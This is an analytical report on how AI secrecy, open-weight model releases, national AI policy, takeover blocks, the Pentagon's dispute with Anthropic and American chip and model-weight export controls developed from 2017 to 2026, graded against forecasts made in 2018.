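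These numbers show that open publication did not end. They are less useful for judging whether the most important results are still published, because thousands of minor papers can't replace one that explains how to build the best model. AI tools have also made papers quicker to write. Daniel Zhang, a policy manager at Stanford's institute for AI, told Albergotti that big companies still published many papers, but these were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models worked.

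Reasoning models are a good test of whether key ideas stayed secret. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it said the model had learned to reason in steps through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. OpenAI did not publish the details of the training, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. It said it hid the reasoning partly for competitive advantage, and also for user experience and safety, since hidden reasoning could be left unpolished for OpenAI to monitor.

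Four months later DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1, with the weights and a paper on the method. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each a reward r, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

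If the model writes 16 answers and 4 are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then adjusts the weights to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Repeating this over many problems produced long chains of reasoning that people had not written for the model to copy.

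Key research did leave the public domain, as Hogarth had forecast, when OpenAI kept o1's training method secret. But within months another company published a working recipe for a similar ability. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how closely that recipe matches o1's training.

### From Llama to Kimi K3

Meta began the run of powerful open-weight models. In February 2023 it gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. In July Meta released Llama 2 under a license that allowed most commercial uses. A year later it released a 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which it presented as a rival to the best closed models.

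In October 2024, State of AI predicted that an open alternative to o1 would surpass it on a range of reasoning tests, and R1 did so within three months. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* describes this as probably its hardest successful forecast. However, the prediction came six years after the forecasts about secrecy, when Llama and several Chinese models had already shown that open models were catching up.

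DeepSeek's success influenced OpenAI. Shortly after R1 appeared, chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. In August 2025 the company released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger one scores 140.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. That is well below the 150.0 of GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later for paying customers and ChatGPT users. An open-weight model that Alibaba had released in July scores 145.8. OpenAI could therefore join the open-weight market without giving away a model nearly as capable as its main product.

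Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the weights on 27 July. The model ranked first on the web development leaderboard, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* gives its score as 1,679 points and its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. On the broader measures used in Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), it was within one generation of the American frontier.

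The largest American open-weight model is Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Nvidia announced the Nemotron 3 family in December 2025 along with some of its training data and software, so it shares more than the weights.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argued in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody had used R1 for anything economically valuable, but that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could do many of the coding tasks that earned Anthropic its revenue.

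People who are free to download a model may not be able to run it. If each of Kimi K3's parameters takes half a byte, the weights alone fill 1.4 trillion bytes, and holding them would take 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Companies, universities and governments can afford to buy or rent that many chips, but most individuals can't run the full model at home.

### The lag behind closed models

The usual way to measure the lag is to find when a closed model first reached an open model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch's index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. The estimate is rough, because Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes Epoch's central estimate for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6.

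| Measured by | Published | Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General, since January 2026 | About 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | August 2026 | Cyberattack and defence | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyberattack and defence | 6–7 months |

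Epoch AI's figures come from its *Open-weight models*, and the institute's come from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). By these measures, open models in late 2026 are roughly four to seven months behind the frontier. The lag is not clearly shrinking, and its size depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

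Measuring the lag in months can also understate how far ahead the leaders are. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4's score from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had by then reached 60. All these comparisons cover only released models, and some laboratories were withholding stronger ones.

### Why companies give weights away

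Chinese companies that release weights do so largely for business reasons. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, kept its main model closed in 2024 but began releasing weights after R1. Its product director, Li Zixuan, said that a company could become famous by releasing a model and then earn money from API access and partnerships. He also said that Americans would not trust a Chinese company's API, so releasing the weights was the only way into the American market (quoted in Cheung and Wang, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

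A shortage of chips is another reason for Chinese companies to release their weights. Webster pointed out that these companies struggle to serve many users and train their next models at the same time. If customers run a model on their own machines, its developer needs fewer chips. American export controls may therefore have encouraged the releases, though Baidu and others had business reasons for them anyway. Sharma compared the strategy to Huawei's in telecommunications, where the cheap part of a system brings in customers for the rest.

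American companies with other products to sell have similar motives. Meta earned its money from advertising, not from selling access to models, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not want to depend on a rival's closed system as Meta had depended on Apple's phones. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter that Microsoft and Nvidia both published in August 2026, argued that customers should not have to depend on one supplier. It also acknowledged that developers lose control of weights once they release them.

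A company that releases weights for commercial reasons can stop for the same reasons. Alibaba has released most of its Qwen models but sells access to Qwen 3 Max without releasing its weights. Chinese media described a dispute inside the company in January 2026 between engineers who wanted full releases and managers who wanted API revenue. ByteDance has kept its Doubao models closed. Meta, once the leading advocate of open weights, offered its Muse Spark model in April 2026 without making the weights available. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes an assessment that a model, apparently Muse Spark, was "not suitable for open sourcing" because of its risks, so fear of misuse may have been part of Meta's reason.

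### What governments want from open models

Beijing's interest in open-weight models is partly strategic. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of the computing power of the United States. Cheung and Wang argued that open weights help make up for this shortage, because developers around the world improve the models and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to them. Free models also win China influence in poorer countries. By 2025 Chinese open models had more downloads than American ones.

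In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for open source and cooperation. Webster noted that Xi also asked for security and control, although some observers took the speech as a firm commitment to open weights. That month Reuters reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would restrict the transfer of certain technology abroad, including in models that foreign customers run on their own computers. It leaves out anything already public through open releases or academic papers, and foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and APIs.

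New open releases are easier to export than other technology but are not exempt from controls. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that they could qualify for automatic licences, and that from 16 October exporters had to register transfers of any technology on the draft list. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for releasing models openly, according to a state-affiliated account's post covered in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

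An American developer can generally put unclassified technology outside export control by publishing it. But under the Chinese draft, a Chinese developer may have to register first, which gives officials a chance to object before the weights are public. The draft, on which public comment closed on 15 November, is a proposal with an interim registration duty, and there is no sign yet that Beijing has used it to stop a release.

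The United States has not banned the release of model weights. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, advised the government to monitor the risks but not to restrict open weights for the time being. A January 2025 licensing rule for weights exempted published ones, and the government withdrew the rule before it took effect. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required licences for foreign access to two Anthropic models, but both were closed-weight models (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

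American measures against Chinese open models have focused on who uses them. As of October 2026, the United States had not imposed a general ban or put the models' developers on the Entity List over claims that they had copied American models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes bans on government purchases and efforts to support American alternatives. Like Beijing, Washington sees open models as a means of influence, so it is reluctant to restrict American ones.

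### Military use

If AI's military value were going to make the field secretive, a rival army's use of open models, which happened in 2024, should have prompted the change. That November, Reuters reported on a paper by Chinese researchers, some of them at the Academy of Military Science, the main research institute of China's armed forces. They had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence.

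ChatBIT was a research project, and it was unclear whether any military unit used it. The researchers had fine-tuned it on only about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta called the model outdated and said its terms forbade military use, but it had no practical way to withdraw weights that were already public. NTIA had warned a few months earlier, in *Geopolitical Considerations*, that rival states could use American open models to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services.

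The response to the Reuters report was the opposite of what a forecaster of secrecy would have expected. Within days, Meta changed its policy to let American defence agencies and contractors use Llama too. The US government did not restrict the release of weights, and Meta continued to publish new models.

China's own open models followed a similar course. In October 2025 Reuters reported about a dozen procurement notices that year in which Chinese military bodies mentioned DeepSeek. It also described an autonomous military vehicle that the state arms maker Norinco said ran on DeepSeek's technology. The notices show what the military wanted to buy, and Norinco was advertising a product, so neither proves that soldiers rely on these models in combat. Still, military interest did not stop DeepSeek from releasing weights.

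Armies have good reasons to prefer open models. With the weights on its own computers, an army can fine-tune a model on classified data without sending anything to the developer, and no foreign company can cut off the service. Cheung and Wang counted this among Beijing's reasons for supporting open weights. The forecasts treated military value as a reason for secrecy, but it can also be a reason to openly release a general model that anyone can adapt.

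Governments are still likely to protect military versions of AI models. China's draft export controls from October would ban exports of AI agents that serve national defence and of core technology in models trained on key national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). A base model can therefore stay public while the data and software that adapt it for war are secret, much like the old distinction between basic research and weapons work.

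### Grading the cause

The main cases of closure between 2020 and 2025 had the following stated or reported reasons.

| What was withheld | Commercial reason | Safety or misuse reason | National security reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's weights, 2020 | Selling access | Cutting off abusers | None given |
| GPT-4's size, data and methods, 2023 | Competition | Safety, which mattered less at the time | None given |
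| Anthropic's research on capabilities, by 2024 | Competition | Not speeding up AI | None given |
| o1's full reasoning, 2024 | Competition | Keeping the reasoning useful for monitoring | None given |
| Some Google DeepMind papers, by 2025 | Competition and Google's image | None reported | None reported |

Commercial reasons appear in all five cases, safety reasons in four, and national security reasons in none. The table can't be used to estimate exact shares, because these are prominent cases and not a random sample. Companies also choose which reasons to announce, which should bias the record towards safety because it sounds better than profit. The fact that OpenAI and Anthropic still admitted to competitive motives is therefore stronger evidence that those motives mattered. Commerce was probably the main cause, and safety a real but smaller one.

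The safety concerns have become more serious. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the update. This is close to what Hogarth feared when he wrote about weapons that are hard to invent and easy to copy. The danger he identified has arrived, but it has not yet ended the open release of such models.

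National security is harder to separate from commerce when the competitor is Chinese. Zhou reported that in October 2026 Anthropic described industrial-scale attempts at distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Anthropic responded by making its models' reasoning harder to extract. This protects its income and also serves the US government's aim of keeping China behind. The security argument became more explicit in 2026, when laboratories held back models over cyberattack risks, but it can't explain decisions made in 2020 or 2023.

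Three of the 2018 claims can now be graded on this evidence.

| Claim | Event | Cause | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Limits on access to powerful AI increase | Partly right: the best models are closed, but strong ones are free to download | Partly right | Not specified |
| 5. OpenAI publishes less of its research | Right for its most advanced work | Partly right: safety counted, but competition counted more | Right: company choice |
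| 6. Certain key research leaves the public domain | Partly right: some methods did, but rivals published similar ones | Mostly wrong: commerce, more than fear of malicious actors | Right: company choice |

OpenAI deserves some credit for claim 5, since it published the forecast in 2018, before it had a product to sell. But its charter gave only safety and security as reasons for publishing less. A reader who relied on it would have expected OpenAI to publish more freely than it did about harmless subjects, such as the size of its models, and to release old models once they posed little risk. OpenAI's need to pay for its computers was a better guide to what it would keep secret.

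## National AI plans and state power over AI companies, 2017 to 2026

Companies made most of the decisions about secrecy, but Hogarth's 2018 essay was mainly about governments. He expected governments to fund domestic AI companies, protect them from foreign buyers and perhaps nationalise them. By 2026 governments had done a good deal of the funding and protecting. They had also promoted open research and open models, which might have surprised a reader of the 2018 forecasts.

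### The national plans

In July 2017, China's government published a plan to keep pace with the leading countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. The planners made open source one of four basic principles. Under that principle, they also called for civilian and military researchers to share results, so they evidently saw no conflict between openness and military use.

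Several other governments followed in the spring of 2018. For those four plans, the table uses the sums Hogarth listed at the time.

| Plan | Money or goal | Approach to openness |
|---|---|---|
| China, July 2017 | World leadership by 2030 | Open source as a basic principle |
| France, March 2018 | €1.5 billion over four years | More public data open to developers |
| Britain, April 2018 | £600 million over several years | "Data trusts" to help organisations share data |
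| EU, April 2018 | €20 billion by 2020 | A shared online platform of AI tools |
| South Korea, May 2018 | $2.2 billion, including $1 billion for AI chips | A public hub of training data and computing |
| United States, July 2025 | No overall sum | Support for open-weight models |

The European Commission promised only €1.5 billion of the European figure from its own money and hoped that member states and companies would provide the rest.

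National strategies then became routine. Stanford's AI Index counted 75 by the end of 2023, starting with Canada's in 2017, and countries such as Kenya have since added theirs. This only weakly supports Hogarth's forecast of growing competition between states, because a strategy is easy to publish and many include little new funding.

In July 2025 the Trump administration released America's AI Action Plan, which said open models had strategic value because they could become global standards. The plan left each developer free to decide whether to release its weights, but proposed to help start-ups and academics get the computing power to work with open models. It also called for federally funded researchers to disclose the non-sensitive datasets they used, and for stricter enforcement of the export controls on chips. The administration was thus encouraging the spread of open models while restricting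 hardware, which fits Bostrom's reasoning about what a government can control.

Some governments funded open models themselves. A state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi released the weights of its Falcon models in 2023, and Swiss public universities released Apertus, along with its training data and code, in 2025. France's public investment bank put money into Mistral, a Paris company that releases the weights of many of its models. Countries without a company like Google have a reason to do this, because they gain more from shared technology than they lose by giving away their own work. AI nationalism can therefore lead to more open publication, at least among countries trying to catch up.

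### Blocked takeovers

Hogarth expected the more forceful actions on his list, such as blocking foreign takeovers, to increase the most. The narrower prediction he made with Benaich, that an OECD government would block such a takeover by June 2019, did not come true.

Governments were meanwhile giving themselves the power to intervene in takeovers of AI companies. Germany had failed to prevent a €4.5 billion Chinese takeover of the robot maker Kuka in 2016, and the case helped build support for an EU law on foreign investment. Under that law, member states have been asked since October 2020 to consider how foreign investment affects critical technologies, including AI, but each state still makes its own decision. China's current rules for reviewing foreign investment took effect in 2021. In January 2022, Britain began requiring buyers to notify the government of certain deals in 17 sensitive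 sectors, including AI.

Britain first used its new law to block a deal in July 2022, when it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. The case was small, and it counts as a blocked partnership rather than a takeover on Hogarth's list.

Two of the promising British companies that Hogarth had named went to foreign buyers in 2024. Japan's SoftBank bought the chip designer Graphcore, and the American private equity firm Thoma Bravo bought the cybersecurity company Darktrace. The British government had acquired the power to intervene but allowed both sales. They are a mild test of whether Britain would intervene, because neither buyer was the kind of AI giant that worried Hogarth, and Graphcore was short of money. The government also did not buy DeepMind back from Google.

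Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, the British chip designer that SoftBank already owned, was a much larger case. The companies announced the deal, worth up to $40 billion, in September 2020. State of AI predicted that year that Nvidia would not complete it. In 2021 it counted the prediction as correct because regulators were still investigating. The companies abandoned the deal in February 2022.

Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm is a poor example of AI nationalism. Britain opened a review on national security and competition grounds, but the strongest action came from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which sued in December 2021 to stop Nvidia, an American company, from making the purchase. The FTC was concerned that Nvidia would control designs its rivals depended on. No government issued a final veto, so the case would not have fulfilled the 2018 prediction even with a later deadline.

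China's action against Meta matched Hogarth's idea much more closely. In late 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a company that makes AI agents, for about $2 billion. Manus had Chinese founders but had moved to Singapore. On 27 April 2026 China's planning agency banned the deal in a one-line statement and told the parties to withdraw it (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). According to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under the 2021 rules.

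Undoing Meta's purchase of Manus took months. In June, Manus's early investors, including the Chinese technology group Tencent, were planning to buy the company back for $2 billion, and Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). By September, Manus was operating independently under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

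Hogarth deserves credit for thinking that political leaders might want to reverse takeovers as well as block them, but he had Britain and Google in mind, and it was China's government that reversed one. The Manus case would not have counted towards his prediction with Benaich even if it had happened earlier, because China does not belong to the OECD. The case also suggests that moving a company's headquarters abroad gives its owners limited protection from the government they left.

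The United States restricted its own citizens' investment in Chinese AI companies, a kind of restriction missing from Hogarth's list. He had expected governments to keep foreign money out of their own companies. He had also noted in 2018 that Washington was considering using an emergency economic law against partnerships between American and Chinese companies. President Biden used that law in 2023 to order limits on American investment in China. The resulting rule took effect in January 2025 and bans Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop certain advanced AI systems.

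### Governments as shareholders

Hogarth mentioned talk of the Chinese government taking 1% "special management shares" in technology companies. A state-backed fund did buy 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary in 2021, and another took a similar stake in an Alibaba unit by early 2023. Such a small stake provides hardly any income, but it can come with a board seat and a say in decisions.

The bigger surprise was in the United States, which for decades had supported companies mainly through grants and tax breaks. On 22 August 2025, President Trump announced a 9.9% government stake in Intel, which Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* describes as a marked change in policy. The government paid largely with grants it had already promised Intel. The stake was worth $42 billion by July 2026, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*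 (2026).

The government's stake in Intel was part of a broader programme. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, counted 30 deals worth $26.7 billion since January 2025, many in minerals and energy. The government chose Intel more for its factories than for reasons to do with AI models. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* notes that Intel is the only US-based company that can make advanced chips, while Nvidia relies on TSMC in Taiwan. The government has taken no stake in Nvidia.

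In the summer of 2026 American politicians began to discuss public ownership of part of the AI laboratories. In June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to put 50% of the voting shares of American AI companies into a public fund. Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion and expected it to pay every American $1,000 a year, or about 5% of its value in total. President Trump said he was also looking for a way to give the public a stake. OpenAI then suggested giving the government 5%, as part of a scheme covering all the leading laboratories. Tom's Hardware reported that none of the others had indicated they would take part.

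Hogarth had expected states to want ownership for the sake of national power, but OpenAI presented the stake as a way for ordinary people to share in the profits from AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). There may be no profits to share for some time, since OpenAI's internal documents projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, according to Fortune (2026). Sanders's plan would give the state real control through voting shares, but it was only a bill. No government has taken over a leading AI company outright.

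Hogarth also expected states to compete for researchers. China did, and in October 2025 it introduced a new visa for young scientists and engineers. In September 2025, however, the United States set a $100,000 fee on new applications for the visa that technology companies use most to hire foreign specialists. A forecast that assumed governments would consistently help their AI industries would have been wrong about this.

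### Public and private money

Investment in AI reached Hogarth's range of 10 to 100 times the $20–30 billion of 2016. At the start of 2026, Amazon planned about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion. Their combined $490–520 billion is roughly 16 to 26 times the 2016 figure. The comparison is loose, because capital spending includes warehouses and offices as well as AI data centres, while the 2016 figure covered research and acquisitions. But including the rest of the industry would raise the total.

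American public spending grew too, from a much lower base. For the 2026 financial year, the Pentagon alone requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, mostly drones and other vehicles. The three companies planned to spend more than 36 times that amount. In 2016, companies spent about 17 to 25 times as much as the government. The categories have changed, so the increase doesn't mean much, but government spending clearly did not catch up.

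Governments often presented private money as a national programme. In January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate at the White House, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres. The money was to come from OpenAI, SoftBank and other investors. The following month President Macron announced €109 billion for AI in France, nearly all of it from private companies and foreign funds.

Britain, the case Hogarth cared about most, came nowhere near the defence-sized AI budget he had imagined. In 2025 it set aside £2 billion over several years for its AI plan. In 2023 the government had made Hogarth chair of a new taskforce on advanced AI, with an initial £100 million. That taskforce is now the AI Security Institute, which mostly tests models made by foreign companies.

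China may be an exception. Bank of America estimated that Chinese capital spending on AI would reach 600–700 billion yuan in 2025, with up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) from the government, which would be more than half. Hogarth's account of the cause therefore fits China fairly well but the United States badly, and most of the world's AI investment was American.

### The antitrust forecast

Hogarth forecast that Google and Amazon would escape American antitrust cases. The Justice Department sued Google 28 months later, in October 2020, over its dominance of internet search, and again in January 2023 over online advertising. The FTC sued Amazon in September 2023. State of AI predicted in 2023 that American or British authorities would examine Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and both did.

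Rivalry with China did not stop officials from pursuing Google. The administration in office when Hogarth wrote brought the first case while it was cutting Huawei off from foreign chips. The only defence of the forecast is that he wrote "for now", and that defence is weak because the administration had not changed.

Google later used his reasoning in its own defence. A judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, and the government proposed to break up the company. In March 2025 Google asked officials to drop the proposal, arguing partly that it would harm American national security. That month the Justice Department withdrew a demand that Google sell its investments in AI companies, citing possible unintended effects on a changing industry, but it still wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser. In September 2025 the judge refused to order the sale of Chrome but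 required Google to share some search data with competitors. He gave weight to the new competition from AI chatbots, so AI did help Google avoid a breakup, but mainly by making the search market more competitive.

### From Project Maven to defence contracts

The strong version of the secrecy forecast assumes that AI will become useful to armies and that its developers will then stop publishing. The first assumption looked doubtful in 2018, when Google decided after protests to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. Hogarth recorded that a week before the decision, co-founder Sergey Brin had told staff it was better for peace if armies worked with international companies like Google than only with nationalistic defence contractors. In June 2018 Google published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance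 that violated international norms.

Employees could influence their own company's decisions but could not prevent the military use of AI. After Google left Maven, the Pentagon used other contractors, and in 2024 it gave the data company Palantir a $480 million contract for the programme's software.

The companies then loosened their own restrictions. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies in January 2024. Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Two of its executives explained the change by citing a global competition for AI leadership and saying that democracies should lead. Their reasoning resembled Hogarth's. By July 2025 the Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI.

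Allen and Chan expected limits on military AI to fail, but they were thinking mainly of treaties. The limits that failed were promises by companies, which abandoned them voluntarily until one company refused to loosen its limits any further.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

Anthropic was an unlikely company for the Pentagon to punish. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, that the company had built a special version for them, and that the military had given it a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

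In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions on Claude with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but still refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, meaning attacks in which the AI acts without human control. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law had not been written with AI surveillance in mind. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

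On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would name it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage military systems, or he might force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Within hours, OpenAI reached its own agreement to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks.

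Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Refused to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | District court, California | Ruled the government's actions illegal |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Upheld the designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

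The California judge found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it. The official justification was a single four-page memorandum. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. The judge also pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

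The appeals court in Washington took a very different view. In April it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority held that Hegseth had acted within the law and the Constitution, and found "ample support" for his decision, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two courts applied different procurement laws, but both considered the Constitution, so the different laws can't fully explain why they disagreed.

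On 20 November the request for a rehearing was still undecided, and the designation stands for now. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. MeriTalk reported in April that the split meant the Pentagon could not buy from Anthropic and its contractors could not use Claude in Pentagon work, but other agencies and other business were unaffected.

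Nobody in 2018 had forecast this kind of conflict. Hogarth's list covers ways a state might help its own AI companies, mostly against foreigners. In this case, a government tried to damage the business of a successful domestic company because the company would not accept the government's terms. The episode supports Allen and Chan's vaguer forecast that some governments would adopt radical policies for AI.

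### Did military work change what companies publish?

There is little sign that state pressure led AI companies to withhold technical results. In the Anthropic dispute, the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on the use of the company's models, and its demands did not concern research papers. The California court found that the government's actions had chilled speech, which may make companies more careful about criticising official policy. That is a real harm, but it is different from withholding research.

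The timing of other events doesn't fit a link between military work and secrecy either. Google published freely while it was working on Maven, and in October 2018, a few months after deciding to leave the project, it published its influential BERT language model, including the weights. OpenAI released its gpt-oss weights in August 2025, two months after winning its Pentagon contract. Anthropic kept its best models' weights private both before and after it began working with the military.

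In 2025, news of Google DeepMind's stricter publication rules came two months after Google dropped its weapons pledge. That timing makes Google the most suggestive case of a link between military work and secrecy, but none of the reported reasons for the rules was military.

### Grading the forecasts about states

| Claim | Event | Cause | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Some governments adopt extraordinary AI policies | Right, but vague | Right | Not specified |
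| 3. Military use of AI expands | Right | Right | Right: armies adopted it and company bans weakened |
| 7. A mostly figurative arms race speeds up | Right | Right | Partly right: companies provided most of the money |
| 8. States block more deals; nationalisation is possible | Mostly right | Mostly right | Right: government vetoes |
| 9. No US antitrust action against Google or Amazon | Wrong from October 2020 | Wrong | Wrong |
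| 10. Public spending rises greatly; total may grow 10–100 times | Right | Mostly wrong outside China | Mostly wrong outside China |
| 14. An OECD government blocks a takeover by June 2019 | Wrong | Not specified | Wrong |

Claim 8 is the hardest to grade. Hogarth said "the next few years", but the clearest case, Manus, came almost eight years later. The screening laws and smaller vetoes came sooner, which is why the mark is generous. Governments also became shareholders and customers of AI companies on a large scale, but Hogarth had put both actions in the milder half of his list, where he expected less growth.

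## Export rules written, withdrawn and rewritten, 2025 and 2026

From 2022 to 2024, each revision of the American chip controls was stricter than the last. That pattern ended in 2025. The US government issued its broadest AI export rule in January 2025 but abandoned it in May. From January 2026 the government let Nvidia apply to sell China much better chips, and in November 2026 it restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Rivalry with China was intense throughout, so it can't by itself explain why the policy changed direction.

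### The January 2025 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) a week before the Biden administration left office. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed that requirement for most destinations. It also imposed the first export control on model weights.

| Destination | Advanced AI chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
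|---|---|---|
| 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No licence for local companies that certified how they would use the chips | No licence, with security conditions |
| Most other countries | Licences up to a national cap | Licence normally refused |
| China, Macau and countries under an American arms embargo | Licence normally refused | Licence normally refused |

The cap for each country in the middle group was a total performance score of 790 million for 2025 to 2027. An Nvidia H100 scores 15,824, so the cap allowed about 50,000 of them. A government could double its cap by giving Washington security assurances. A single buyer could also import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

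Companies could far exceed the cap if BIS approved their security. An approved company from the middle group could have the equivalent of 320,000 H100s in one country by 2027. BIS chose these limits to keep such companies' computing power about 12 months behind what the most advanced models needed. Approved companies from partner countries could build almost anywhere, but could put no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the partner group and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. Approved American companies had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

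Earlier controls aimed to keep chips from China, but this one would have influenced where the world's largest data centres were built. It put friendly countries such as India, Poland and Switzerland in the middle group.

### The control on model weights

BIS gave AI model weights their own entry on the control list, 4E091. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which would take 50,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed about 58 days.

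BIS argued that weights were the part of a model most worth protecting because training new ones required thousands of advanced chips, while model designs and code were often public or fairly easy to reconstruct. A thief could also copy weights and send them anywhere instantly. Bostrom had made much the same argument about computing power.

The rule still let foreign customers use American models over the internet. It exempted open-weight models because BIS knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged that, for the time being, their benefits outweighed their risks. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since a hostile state would have no reason to steal it. Each time a stronger open model was released, the rule would therefore have covered fewer closed models.

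This meant developers could avoid the licence requirement by publishing the weights for everyone, including people in China. Few would have wanted to, since they were already keeping their best weights private to make money. The control would have added a legal restriction on top of commercial secrecy without making anyone stop publishing.

The threshold was also only a rough measure of danger. A week after BIS issued the rule, DeepSeek released R1, whose base model had taken roughly 3 × 10^24 operations to train, about a thirtieth of the threshold. BIS had acknowledged that better measures than training computation might become available.

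### The withdrawal

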